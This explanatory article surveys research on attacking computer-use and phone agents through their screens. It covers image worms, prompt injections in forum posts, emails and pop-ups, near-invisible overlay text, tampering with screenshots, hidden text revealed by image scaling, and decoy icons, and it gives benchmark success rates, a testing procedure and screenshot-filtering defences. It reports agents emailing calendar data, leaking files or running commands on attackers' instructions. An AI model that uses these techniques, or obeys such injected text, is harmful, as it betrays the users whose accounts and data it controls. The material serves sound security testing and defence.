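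In simulations with 256 agents, over 99% had written the attacker's text at least once by round 24. Smaller albums slowed the spread because new pictures pushed the attacker's image out sooner. By round 16, 68% to 78% of agents had written the text when albums held two pictures, compared with 86% to 94% when they held ten. When the researchers allowed only very small changes to the image, it sometimes spread from album to album but stopped making the agents write the text.

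In the best-known result, the image reached almost all of one million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. According to the paper's opening figure, this spread began with a single infected agent, but according to the experimental section, the researchers gave the image to 1,024 agents to save computation. A single starting agent is also very unlikely under the equation. Even with perfect transmission and no losses, the number of agents with the image grows by only half per round on average, so one agent would lead to about 290,000 after 31 rounds, less than a third of the population.

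The simulation was also much easier for the attacker than a social network would be. The agents received the image directly rather than as a small part of a screenshot, and the rules of the chat required them to send pictures to each other. Most simulations used only one model, although an image prepared for two models also spread through a mixed group. In one version, the agents wrote a harmful command, but the function it called was a placeholder that printed a message.

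For a worm to spread among computer-use agents, each hijacked agent would have to hijack more than one other on average. Suppose each new post reaches 200 agents, 1% of them use a matching model, and the image makes 40% of those repost it. Each hijacked agent then hijacks an average of 200 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.8 others, so the worm dies out. If 5% use a matching model, each hijacks an average of 4 others, and the worm can spread quickly. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the spread depends on many people using the same model. The agents would also have to be logged in to accounts they could post from.

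Text worms don't require a matching image model. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a message that gets an agent to change its configuration file, which the agent's software loads at the start of every session. The agent then includes the full message in its posts to shared channels, where other agents can receive it.

But text doesn't spread easily either. *Mind Viruses* (2026) placed posts on a test social network for agents and counted an infection only if the target agent copied the idea into its permanent files. Some posts infected Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, even though agents were much more sceptical of posts than of direct messages. But infected agents often reworded the idea in their own posts, and the reworded versions were very likely to fail. An agent that reposted an image wouldn't rewrite it, but the social network might resize or compress it. Gu and colleagues' image could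 survive resizing and compression when they prepared it for them and allowed larger changes to its pixels.

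## Changes a person could read or notice, and what they do to commercial agents

The weights of Claude, GPT-6 and Gemini are secret, so an attacker can't calculate a malicious image patch directly for an agent that runs on one of them. It is much easier to write text the agent will read, or to add something to the screen that it will mistake for part of the interface. The attacker can test these attacks on the commercial agent itself, and the same text or fake button often works on several models.

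People can, in principle, see such changes, which is a drawback for the attacker. But a user who has handed a task to an agent may not be watching the screen, and some of these attacks use text that only a model can read.

### Instructions in posts, messages and files

The simplest attack is a comment that tells the agent to do something harmful. A person reading a forum knows that strangers wrote the comments and can ignore a suspicious one, but an agent sees the comment in the same screenshot as the site's own buttons and headings. An agent asked to install a program is also looking for instructions to follow, so the attacker only has to add an extra step to the real ones.

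*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a virtual Linux computer connected to private copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. The attacker could write only where an ordinary user could, and had no access to the model or the user's request. The injected text claimed that a harmful step was necessary for the task discussed on the page, then gave the genuine steps. The researchers combined each of nine harmless tasks with each of 24 harmful goals. They tested every combination with both a vague and a specific user request, and with the harmful step written both in ordinary language and as code, for a total of 864 cases.

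In the main experiment, each agent ran each case three times, starting on the page with the injected text. An attack counted as successful if a program found the harmful change after at least one run. Attacks succeeded in 66.2% of cases against an agent based on GPT-4o, 42.9% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's computer-use tools, and 7.6% against Operator, an early OpenAI agent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average success rate per run could be between 14%, if each successful case succeeded only once, and 43%, if each succeeded all three times.

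The researchers also had a language model judge whether each agent had tried to do what the attacker wanted. On the forum, no agent sent the user's files to the attacker, but the GPT-4o agent tried to in 88% of these cases. It failed because copying and uploading a file takes several steps, and it wasn't good enough at operating a computer to complete them.

Liao and colleagues found that attacks worked better in chat messages than in forum comments or shared files. They suggest that agents trust direct messages more, and that sending data to someone looks normal in a chat. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect of context in tests with malicious emails. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when asked to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when asked to summarize them. In Liao and colleagues' tests, attacks also worked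 less well when the user's request was more specific, presumably because the agent relied less on the page to work out what to do.

Text can also influence an agent without sounding like a command. *MIRAGE* took screenshots of ten phone apps and replaced ordinary user content, such as reviews and profile texts, with lures written to suit the page. One model found text that a user could have written, another wrote the lure, and an image editor inserted it in the app's style. This produced 1,111 altered screenshots from 96 originals. Five models chose the attacker's action in 23.0% to 30.2% of cases.

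The attacker's goal affected the success rate much more than the choice of model did. Lures meant to make the agent wait or open an external link were among the most effective, and the highest success rate for any goal was 88%. Attempts to make the agent follow another user, grant a permission or end its task worked in 17% to 26% of cases. Average success rates also varied by app, from 20% on TikTok to 43% on Amazon, where reviews and product descriptions give an attacker more room for lures.

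The success rates may include ordinary mistakes, because *MIRAGE* didn't run the same tasks on clean screenshots. If the attacker wanted a swipe and the model would have swiped at the wrong moment anyway, the attack still counts as a success. The study also covered only one step per task, and it tested general models such as GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL rather than models trained specifically to operate screens.

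More realistic screenshots did not fool more models. In a sample of 200, the correlation between a screenshot's realism, as scored by a language model, and the share of models it fooled was −0.03. However, the pipeline had already rejected the worst-looking images, so this result doesn't show whether an obviously fake screenshot would work as well.

### Pop-ups

People usually recognize an advertisement by its position and style, and know it is unrelated to what they are doing. An agent has to work out whether a pop-up is an obstacle, a legitimate question or part of its task.

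Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, added misleading pop-ups to two existing sets of agent tests, one for desktops and one for websites. Agents clicked them 86% of the time on average, and their success rate on the user's tasks fell by 47%. Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups or labelling them as advertisements didn't help.

Cao and colleagues criticized the study for giving the attacker inside knowledge and for measuring only clicks, which aren't necessarily harmful. They therefore tested whether agents would carry out harmful tasks, including changing files and sending private data to the attacker. They built imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service, with 306 test cases in all. The attacker's instructions appeared in pop-ups on the first three and in messages on the other two. Three language models voted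 on whether the agent had completed the task, and the result matched human judgement 95% of the time.

The table shows how often the agents completed the attacker's task. These models are now old, but the pattern is informative.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
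| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser only | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser only | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

The two computer-use agents resisted pop-ups better than messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet explicitly recognized the attack in about two-thirds of cases on Booking.com and BBC News, but neither agent did so in more than 16% of cases on email. A pop-up with instructions looks out of place on a news site, whereas emails normally contain requests.

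Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed nearly every pop-up when it ran in Browser Use, an open-source framework, but far fewer in Anthropic's own system. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the defences Anthropic had added. Those defences may explain part of it, but the two kinds of agent were tested on different cases, and on Messenger the browser agent was safer.

### Text too faint for people to see

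On a phone, another app can draw over what the agent sees. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used such overlays to attack five open-source agent frameworks: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. In each, the agent runs on a PC, receives screenshots from an Android phone and sends back taps and text over a debugging connection. The researchers assume the user has installed a malicious app, which may have ordinary permissions but doesn't control the phone's operating system.

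One attack covers the screen with a transparent layer of very faint text. At 2% opacity, each pixel of the text mixes 2% text colour with 98% background, so black letters on a white page lower the brightness from 255 to about 250. That change is as small as many adversarial perturbations, but the attacker doesn't have to calculate anything because the changed pixels form ordinary letters. The researchers cite earlier work for the claim that people don't notice text below about 5% opacity, though a bright screen and a plain background might make the text easier to spot.

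Six models were asked to read a harmless phrase displayed at five levels of opacity from 2% to 20%, with 20 trials at each level. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it every time, even at 2%. At that level, Qwen3-VL-Plus read it 19 times and AutoGLM-Phone, a small model for phone agents, read it 18 times.

This shows that the models can see the text, but not that they would follow it. An attacker still needs wording that gets the agent to comply, just as they would on a forum. The faint overlay mainly keeps the user from reading the wording too.

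Text can also hide where the phone has no visible screen. Many phones have rounded corners, but a screenshot is a full rectangle, so it includes pixels that the user never sees. If the corner has a radius of R pixels, the hidden strip at a distance y below the top edge has this width:

w = R − √(R² − (R − y)²)

On a Google Pixel 4, R is 132. At y = 12, the strip is 132 − √(132² − 120²) ≈ 77 pixels wide, enough for a few small words. All five agents read a short command that the researchers put in such a corner. As with the faint text, the test was whether the agents recognized the words.

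On Android phones, instructions can also reach an agent through the accessibility tree, a route that *Not an A11y* (2026) examines.

### Screenshots altered on their way to the model

An outsider usually can't edit the screenshot itself, but another app on the phone could do so with four of the five phone frameworks. These four save each screenshot in storage that other apps can reach, then copy it to the PC. Zhang, Xie and colleagues measured a gap of 50 to 500 milliseconds between the two steps, 210 on average, during which their app could change the file. The app succeeded in at least 19 of 20 trials against each of the four. The fifth, MobA, sends the screenshot straight to the PC, so the app had no file to alter.

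Even a user watching the phone closely would see nothing, because the screen itself never changes. But some frameworks keep the screenshots, and someone might look at them later, so the researchers also tried hiding content in colour alone. An image can be divided into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and people are much less sensitive to small differences in colour than in brightness. The researchers embedded the icon of WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, in the colour channels of a picture that looked plain white, and the models still identified the icon.

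Their most serious demonstration combined several weaknesses. The user asked AppAgent to send a WeChat message to a friend. Faint text made to look like a system notice got the agent to wait a few seconds, which gave the malicious app more time. The app then altered the next screenshot to include instructions on what to type. AppAgent inserted this text into a command on the PC without making it safe, and the PC ran part of it as a separate command.

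The command only saved the name of the current folder to a file, but it meant that an app on the phone could run commands on the user's PC, which Android's protections can't prevent. In this case the model obeyed the hidden text twice. The researchers don't report how often the whole chain works. When they tested the last step separately, text on the screen opened the PC's calculator in all 20 trials on each of four frameworks. Open-AutoGLM resisted because it encodes the text before passing it on.

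Zhang, Xie and colleagues also propose, but didn't test, sending the victim a picture with instructions hidden in its colours. The agent would capture the picture in a screenshot while using a messaging app, so the attacker wouldn't need a malicious app. Messaging services often compress pictures, which tends to discard fine colour detail, so the instructions might not survive.

### Text that appears when an image shrinks

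A user and a model may see the same picture at different sizes. In the blog post *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits shows how an attacker can exploit this with a picture that looks harmless at full size but shows readable instructions when software shrinks it for the model.

Bicubic scaling, a common way to shrink images, computes each new pixel as a weighted average of 16 old pixels in a four-by-four block. The four middle pixels count far more than those at the edge, and in one version of the formula each has a weight of about 0.32. If an attacker brightens only those four by 50 steps each, the new pixel becomes about 63 steps brighter. The average brightness of the original block, which is roughly what a person sees from a normal distance, rises by only 12.5 steps.

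Trail of Bits hid its text in dark parts of a picture. It adjusted the pixels that most affect the shrunken version, so that the background turned red there while the letters stayed black. Programs shrink images in different ways, so the company first had to find out which method each product used. It submitted test images with checkerboards, circles and slanted edges, and examined the results.

The attack worked on Google products including the Gemini website, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, another company's AI service. In the most harmful case, a user gave a picture to Gemini CLI, an assistant that runs in a terminal. The hidden text made the assistant email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. Gemini CLI was connected to Zapier, a service that links apps, with default settings that approved every action automatically, so the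 user had no chance to refuse.

In these cases, the user gave the picture directly to the model. Hiding text would be harder on the screen of a computer-use agent. Anthropic's sample code may shrink a laptop screenshot to 88% of its width and height. If the software did this by keeping some pixels and dropping the rest, it would keep about 77% of them, so the hidden text would also be visible on the original screen. A 3,840 by 2,160 screenshot would shrink to about 37% of its width and height and keep only 14% of its pixels. The attack is therefore more plausible on large, high-resolution screens, although the picture would also have to appear at the size the attacker had planned for.

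### Extra icons and false screens

An attacker can sometimes use a misleading button instead of written instructions. People who know a program notice when a button is missing or new, but an agent searches each screenshot for something that matches the next step, so it may click a similar icon nearby.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, added harmless icons from real programs to screenshots. They started with 885 cases in which two specialized models had clicked the right place on the original screenshot, and excluded any that the model under test got wrong before icons were added. A vision-language model suggested which icons to add and where, and a program took the closest matches from a large collection. The icons could not cover the correct button or look almost identical to it. If the tested model still clicked correctly, the program kept the most promising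 version and added more icons, for up to five rounds of three attempts.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked the wrong place at least once in 22.2% of cases, compared with about 3.2% with randomly scattered icons. The rate was 7.0% after the first round. The most vulnerable models with reliable results, such as GUI-Owl-7B and OpenCUA-7B, reached about 52% after five rounds.

Icons chosen for one model also worked against another. UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed its target in 33.0% of cases with icons chosen by testing on that model, and in 34.4% with icons chosen for GUI-Owl. Icons transfer between models far better than image patches with hidden commands do, probably because similar icons confuse many models for the same reason.

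A stricter criterion requires the model to click one of the added icons, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in about 15% of cases. The study didn't measure the consequences of these clicks, and a wrong click may do no harm.

The attacker in this study also has considerable advantages, because they know which button the agent should click next and can put icons almost anywhere around it. A seller who can upload only a product photo couldn't do this, but a website's owner or an app that draws over other apps could.

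*MobileProbe* (2026), a framework for testing phone agents, compares several ways of misleading an agent through the screen. It rates imitations of interface elements as useful only for making the agent misidentify something, and notifications as severely limited. It therefore concentrates on malicious text and false dialog boxes inside apps, which an attacker can use to request almost anything.

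Imitating a whole screen can still be enough to steal a password. Zhang, Xie and colleagues told each of their five phone agents to log in to WeChat. As soon as WeChat opened, the malicious app covered it with a copy of the login page. All five agents entered the user's details in all 20 trials. The attack only works if the user has granted the malicious app access to Android's accessibility service, which lets it see which app is open.

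The agent in this test had just been told to log in, so it had good reason to expect a password prompt. Many people would probably have fallen for the same page, although The Hacker News, a security news site, remarks that a person might hesitate at an unexpected prompt.

### How commercial agents have fared

The 2026 version of Liao and colleagues' paper shows what happened as Anthropic's agents became more capable. The researchers gave seven agents 50 tasks from their collection, and each agent now had to find the page with the injected text on its own. The table's third column counts the runs in which an agent failed to reach that page or couldn't finish the harmful task.

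| Agent | Attack succeeded | Agent lacked the skill | Agent, safety check or user stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 5 of 50 (10%) | 6 | 33 |
| Operator, every request approved | 21 of 50 (42%) | 13 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 50 (50%) | 22 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 (48%) | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 (83%) | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 0 | 25 |

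In most of the remaining runs, the agent ignored the injected text or stopped for no clear reason.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to carry out the attack in half of the tasks, almost always because it got lost or made a mistake. Opus 4.5 was much better at using a computer, which made it much more dangerous when attacked. Opus 4.6 recognized the attack in half of the tasks and carried it out in the other half. This is clear progress, because when the older agents failed to do harm, it was nearly always by accident. But these results don't justify letting Opus 4.6 handle untrusted text unsupervised.

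The researchers picked the 50 tasks on which attacks had succeeded most often in the first experiment, so the percentages are higher than they would be for a random selection and don't apply to everyday use. But this can't explain why Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did worse than their predecessors, because the researchers had picked the tasks using older agents.

Operator's safeguards made a large difference to how often attacks succeeded. It had a program that looked for prompt injections and a rule that it should ask the user before important actions. In the first experiment by Liao and colleagues, with 864 cases, the success rate was 7.6% if they assumed that the user stopped the agent whenever one of these checks caught the attack, and 30.9% if they assumed that the user approved everything. A rate measured with the checks on therefore depends partly on an assumption about how carefully people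 read warnings.

None of these tests includes Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, so the older rates are a poor guide to newer models. Figures from different sources may not be comparable, because tests can differ in whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the attacker could revise the text after each failure. Liao and colleagues used a fixed template for their injected text, but a determined attacker would keep rewriting it until it worked.

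### Use outside research

Trail of Bits showed in tests that hidden text could work on products people were already using. Zidong Zhang, first author of the phone study, told The Hacker News that his team had no evidence of anyone using its techniques outside a controlled setting.

The phone attacks work only if the user has installed a malicious app, turned on debugging and started an agent. The study didn't cover iPhones or the assistants that phone makers build in, such as Samsung's Bixby.

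Zhang's team emailed the maintainers of the five frameworks before publishing and told The Hacker News that nobody had replied. None of the projects had published a security policy or a dedicated way to report weaknesses. When The Hacker News checked the code on 17 July 2026, more than two weeks after the study appeared, the flaws it looked for were still there. One of the projects, Open-AutoGLM, had more than 25,000 stars on GitHub, and its installation guide tells users how to turn on debugging. Someone who follows the guide has met every condition for the tested attacks except installing the malicious app.

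## How to test an agent against such changes

A company has to test its own agent to learn how vulnerable it is, because results for other agents may not apply. The following procedure draws mainly on two studies. Liu and colleagues ran 600 image attacks on test computers, and Liao and colleagues put harmful instructions in forum comments, chat messages and shared files.

1. Set up an isolated computer with invented data and save its starting state.
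2. Choose what the attacker can change and what they know.
3. Choose harmless tasks that the agent can already finish.
4. Define the harmful change and write a program that checks for it.
5. Run the tasks without an attack and with harmless changes to the screen.
6. Run the attacks, restoring the starting state each time and recording every stage.
7. Report how often the agent finished the user's task as well as how often the attack succeeded.

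### An isolated computer with invented data

In a successful attack, the agent actually deletes the folder or sends the file. Liao and colleagues therefore ran their agents in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps harmful actions away from the real one. They filled it with invented files and hosted their own copies of websites, because OSWorld, the test environment they built on, gives the browser unrestricted access to live sites.

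A virtual machine can also return to a saved state. Suppose one attack copies a file into the attacker's folder. If the file is still there when the next run starts, the checking program will report a second successful attack even if the agent did nothing wrong. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of prompt injections for testing browser agents, restored the same state before every attempt.

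The company with the office-supplies agent would need a local copy of the shop, an invented order list and a card number that can't pay for anything. The agent should have the same model, settings and safeguards as in normal use, because changing any of them could affect the result.

### The attack and the user's task

The threat model determines which attacks to test. For the office-supplies agent, the obvious choice is an altered product photo. Because that agent uses an open-weight model, the tester should assume that the attacker has the weights. For an agent that runs on Claude or GPT-6, the tester should focus mostly on readable text and misleading buttons. In either case, the tester should prepare the attack on one set of requests and screens and test it on another, because the attacker won't know the user's exact situation.

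The agent must be able to finish the user's task, and the task must be harmless so that any harm comes from the attack. Liao and colleagues checked this before they added any injections. Han and colleagues also required the agent to choose a product other than the attacker's when there was no attack. One clean run isn't enough to check this, because an agent that chooses the attacker's product 20% of the time without an attack will pass 80% of the time, and may then choose that product by chance in the next run.

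The tester also has to decide where each run begins. Liao and colleagues' attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in all 50 selected tasks when the agent started on the page with the injected text, and in half of them when it had to find the page itself. For Operator with every request approved, the rates were 94% and 42%. Starting on the page tests how the agent reacts to an attack, while having it find the page is closer to normal use. The researchers had picked these tasks because the attacks often succeeded when the agent started on the page, which probably exaggerates the gap.

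### What counts as success

A tester can look for the attacker's text in the model's answer, the attacker's action in the parser's output, or a harmful change on the computer. The harmful change is the best main measure because it is what the owner wants to prevent. In Liu and colleagues' study, the success rate was 84.5% when measured by text but 20.3% when measured by real changes, and Han and colleagues found low success rates for earlier image attacks when they counted only executed clicks. The text is still worth recording because a more capable version of the agent may carry out commands that the current one only writes.

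Chen and colleagues defined success before they tested each injection, so that a tester can't later count any odd behaviour as a hijack. Their program checks the state of the test environment, the agent's final answer, or both. Checking the answer matters because an agent can reveal a secret there without changing any files.

Some researchers have a language model judge the runs instead. Liao and colleagues warn that a prompt injection can mislead the judge as well as the agent. They used a language model only to decide whether an agent had attempted the harmful task, which a check of the final files can't always reveal.

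### Controls

A control is a run that differs from the attack in one respect, so that the tester can tell what caused the result.

| Control | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The normal screen, with no patch | How often the agent fails or causes the harmful change anyway |
| A harmless patch, such as a piece of an ordinary screenshot | Whether any added picture disturbs the agent |
| A random patch with equally large pixel changes | Whether meaningless noise has the same effect |
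| The attacker's patch in a different position | How precisely the attacker has to place it |

Liu and colleagues gave their harmless patches the same size and position as the attacker's. These patches caused no new kinds of failure compared with runs without a patch. The attacker's patches stopped working when they were shifted. If one had still worked, that would have indicated a more dangerous attack.

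When the change is readable text, the best control is the same page without the injection. Chen and colleagues' collection contains 38,675 such pairs, with the same user task for both pages in a pair. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection comes from a real website that a commercial browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026.

### A record of every stage

Liu and colleagues kept the screenshots, the model's answers, the parsed actions, the software's logs and the results of the final check. These records show whether an agent resisted an attack or never encountered it. Suppose an attack succeeds in 20 of 100 runs, but the attack image was visible in only 40. The overall success rate is 20%, but the attack worked half the time when the agent could see the image. A small change to the page layout could make the attack much more dangerous by making the image visible more often.

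The tester should also record whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0% but is useless. Liao and colleagues found that giving agents the accessibility tree could make attacks less successful but could also make the agents worse at ordinary tasks.

The two results for each run are more useful when combined. If the agent causes harm and finishes the task, the user may never notice the harm. If it does neither, the attack may have disrupted it, or it may have failed as it sometimes does without an attack. The runs without a patch show how common such failures are.

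### What no successes in 120 runs can prove

None of Liu and colleagues' 120 attacks on UI-TARS-1.5-7B caused the intended change. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)¹²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/120) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5%

If an attack image never succeeds during a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a success, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A test with fewer than about 150 runs can't rule out a success rate of 2%, which would be serious for an agent that encounters the image every day.

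The bound is too low if the runs' results are correlated. If Liu and colleagues' four user tasks always produced the same result for a given goal and page, the 120 cases would contain only 30 independent results, and the upper bound would rise to about 9.5%. The bound also applies only to the attack in the test, and a better image might succeed far more often.

### Repeated exposure and repeated attempts

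An agent may take hundreds of screenshots in a day. If each of 200 screenshots has an independent 1% chance of causing a hijack, the chance of at least one hijack is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.134 ≈ 87%

This calculation could be reasonable for an agent that sees 200 unrelated pages, each with a different image. It fails for a fixed wallpaper, because screenshots of the same desktop are nearly identical. With greedy decoding, a model should give the same answer to the same text and picture, so a failed attack will keep failing until something changes.

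One of Aichberger and colleagues' patches, which the agent saw several steps into a task, had an average success rate of 0.42 on new screens at temperature 0. The standard deviation was 0.50, about the highest possible for values between 0 and 1, so the patch apparently worked on some screens and failed completely on others.

If a wallpaper always works on 1% of desktops and never on the rest, its average success rate per screenshot is 1%, and a user's chance of a hijack is also 1%, even after 200 screenshots. Among 1,000 such users, the attacker would hijack about 10 agents. If each screenshot instead had an independent 1% chance of working, the attacker would hijack about 870. Real desktops probably fall somewhere in between because icons and windows move. Testing 20 different desktops ten times each would therefore reveal much more than testing one desktop 200 times.

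An attacker may also try again with a different image or message. The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the threat model. A stranger can send dozens of emails, while the maker of a wallpaper may get only one chance. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports the share of scenarios in which the agent resists all of the first k attempts. If the attacker succeeds in 5 of 100 scenarios on the first attempt and in another 35 by the 150th, resistance is 95% after one attempt and 60% after 150.

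*SIR* (2026), a study of automated attacks on computer-use agents, allows ten runs per task and counts how many the attacker needs for a first success. It averages this count only over tasks where the attack eventually succeeds, so an agent that fails on the first run of one task and resists the attack on 99 others gets the same average as an agent that fails on the first run of all 100. The average is useful only alongside the overall success rate.

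### Accidental disturbances

Agents also fail when nobody is attacking them. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AgentHijack: Benchmarking Computer Use Agent Robustness to Common Environment Corruptions*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. Despite its name, the benchmark is unrelated to Liu and colleagues' attack study. It adds nine common disturbances to OSWorld's 369 tasks, making 3,321 test cases.

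The table shows how many tasks two agents completed.

| Disturbance | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Pop-ups | 10.3% | 15.5% |
| Changed screen resolution | 11.7% | 14.3% |
| Marks on the screen | 23.3% | 20.4% |
| Subtitles | 22.8% | 19.3% |
| Overlapping windows | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| Accidental clicks | 22.5% | 14.4% |
| Minimized application | 20.8% | 15.2% |
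| No network connection | 22.0% | 19.8% |
| Login or identity check | 10.5% | 9.4% |

The benchmark's project page gives UI-TARS-1.5-7B an average success rate of 18.7% under disturbance, a loss of 5.5 percentage points, but this average includes the undisturbed tasks. Without them, the average is 18.1% and the loss is 6.1 points, about a quarter of the agent's successes.

The agent sometimes clicked on pop-ups even when they didn't cover the button it needed. When an accidental click opened a menu, it responded to the menu instead of continuing with the task. It also kept trying to work without a network connection or a password.

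To interpret an attack, a tester needs to know how ordinary pop-ups and resolution changes affect the agent. If an ordinary pop-up already makes the agent fail more than half the tasks it would otherwise complete, a similar drop with a malicious pop-up may not be due to its wording. These changes are also common enough that the agent's owner should want to know their effects anyway.

This benchmark measures an agent's average performance under ordinary disturbances. An attacker looks for the change that does the most damage, so good results on the benchmark don't show that an agent can resist attacks.

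The benchmark is also less informative about weak agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed only 4.2% of the undisturbed tasks in this setup, or about 16 of 369, so the changes could cause few additional failures. The step limit, which the paper gives as 15 in one place and 10 in another, may have contributed to such low scores.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and prepares the attack accordingly. Suppose a company adds a filter that blocks 500 known malicious sentences, then tests it with those same sentences. The filter will get a perfect score, but an attacker who learns how it works can write a new sentence that it doesn't block. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed 12 recent defences, with success rates above 90% for most of them. The original evaluations of most of the 12 had reported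 rates near zero.

Chen and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested browser agents. Injections from their collection succeeded in only a few percent of tasks when the researchers reused them unchanged. After the researchers repeatedly revised the injections based on the agents' reactions, the injections succeeded in 78.8% of tasks on average and 95.4% against the most vulnerable agent.

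Some of this increase could come from making more attempts rather than better ones. An attack that succeeds 3% of the time has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. To separate the two effects, a tester can run the unchanged attack as many times as the adaptive one.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compared an adaptive jailbreak attack with simple repetition. Over ten turns, an attacking model that could learn from its failures did no better than ten independent repetitions of its first attempt would have. An attack designed to adapt can therefore still be too weak to test a defence properly.

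The tester should give the attacker full details of the defence and enough attempts to use them. The attack has to defeat the defence and hijack the agent in the same run, because changing an image to get past a filter may stop the image from controlling the model. The results should state how many attempts the attacker had and what the attacker could see after each one.

### Signs of a misleading test

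A low attack success rate doesn't show that an agent is secure if the agent is too weak to finish either the user's task or the attacker's. Liao and colleagues left UI-TARS-1.5-7B out of their study because it had trouble opening files and finding web pages. In Sun and colleagues' benchmark, it completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks even without disturbances. No attack on it succeeded in Liu and colleagues' study, but given this weakness, that result is poor evidence that it can resist attacks.

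A test of a defence should also show that the same attack works when the defence is off. Without this comparison, a failed attack could mean either that the defence works or that the attack was badly made.

Asking a model whether a page contains an injection isn't a sufficient test. Chen and colleagues found that some models recognized injections when asked to look for them but followed the same injections while carrying out a task.

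It is also important to check which safeguards were on. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* tested Gemini models without safety classifiers or other defences outside the model, so a Google product with those defences might do better.

Missing runs can also change a result. Liao and colleagues report an 83% attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, based on 38 successes in 46 tasks, while the other agents had 50 tasks. If the attack had failed in all four missing tasks, the rate would have been 76%.

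## Cleaning or screening the screenshot

An agent's owner can try to stop an attack before the model acts on it, by altering each screenshot to damage any perturbation in it or by running a detector that blocks suspicious screenshots. Whoever trains the model can also make it less sensitive to attacks. None of these measures limits what the agent can do, so an attack that gets past them can cause as much harm as it would without them.

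### Why altering an image can break an attack

A perturbation depends on thousands of small changes with particular sizes and directions. Blurring disturbs them by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Suppose that, along a row of pixels, the middle pixel has a weight of ½ and each neighbour a weight of ¼. If an attacker has changed three adjacent pixels by +16, −16 and +16, the change to the middle pixel becomes:

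½ × (−16) + ¼ × 16 + ¼ × 16 = 0

The blur removes changes that alternate from pixel to pixel. But if the attacker raises three adjacent pixels by 16, the middle one keeps the full change.

The same blur damages text. A one-pixel-wide black line (brightness 0) on a white page (255) turns mid-grey (128), and the white pixels beside it drop to 191. The strokes of small letters and digits may be only one or two pixels wide, so the agent could misread a price.

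JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually in larger steps for the fine ones because people notice them less. With a step of 20, a pattern of strength 8 rounds to 0 and disappears, but one of strength 12 rounds up to 20. The edges of small letters consist largely of fine patterns, so compression leaves smudges around them.

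Many models divide an image into a grid of small squares, and cropping shifts the picture relative to that grid. This could stop an attack that works only in one position, like the one Liu, Sun and colleagues tested. Cropping would probably do less against WebMirage, which usually still worked after its image had moved. It can also cut off a button the agent needs.

In tests on real agents, random noise sometimes weakens attacks a great deal, but the reason is less obvious. Goodfellow and colleagues' simple model adds up the effects of all the pixels, so random changes nearly cancel out and would hardly weaken an attack. The attacks that noise weakens must therefore depend on fine details that the model leaves out.

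### Tests against Chameleon and WebMirage

Han and colleagues applied four filters to every product image on a page, and Zhang and colleagues added noise to the images users upload to a site. Noise of 8 changes each colour value at random by up to 8. The last column shows how often the agent still did its task correctly without an attack.

| Attack | Filter | Attack success without filter | Attack success with filter | Clean tasks with filter |
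|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebMirage | JPEG, quality 75 | 91.9% | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| WebMirage | Blur, radius 1.0 | 91.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| WebMirage | Noise of 8 | 91.9% | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| WebMirage | Noise of 16 | 91.9% | 45.7% | 58.5% |
| Chameleon on LLaVA-1.5-13B | Noise of 8 | 60.8% | 11.8% | Not reported |
| Chameleon on OS-Atlas-Base-7B | Noise of 8 | 26.4% | 1.1% | Not reported |

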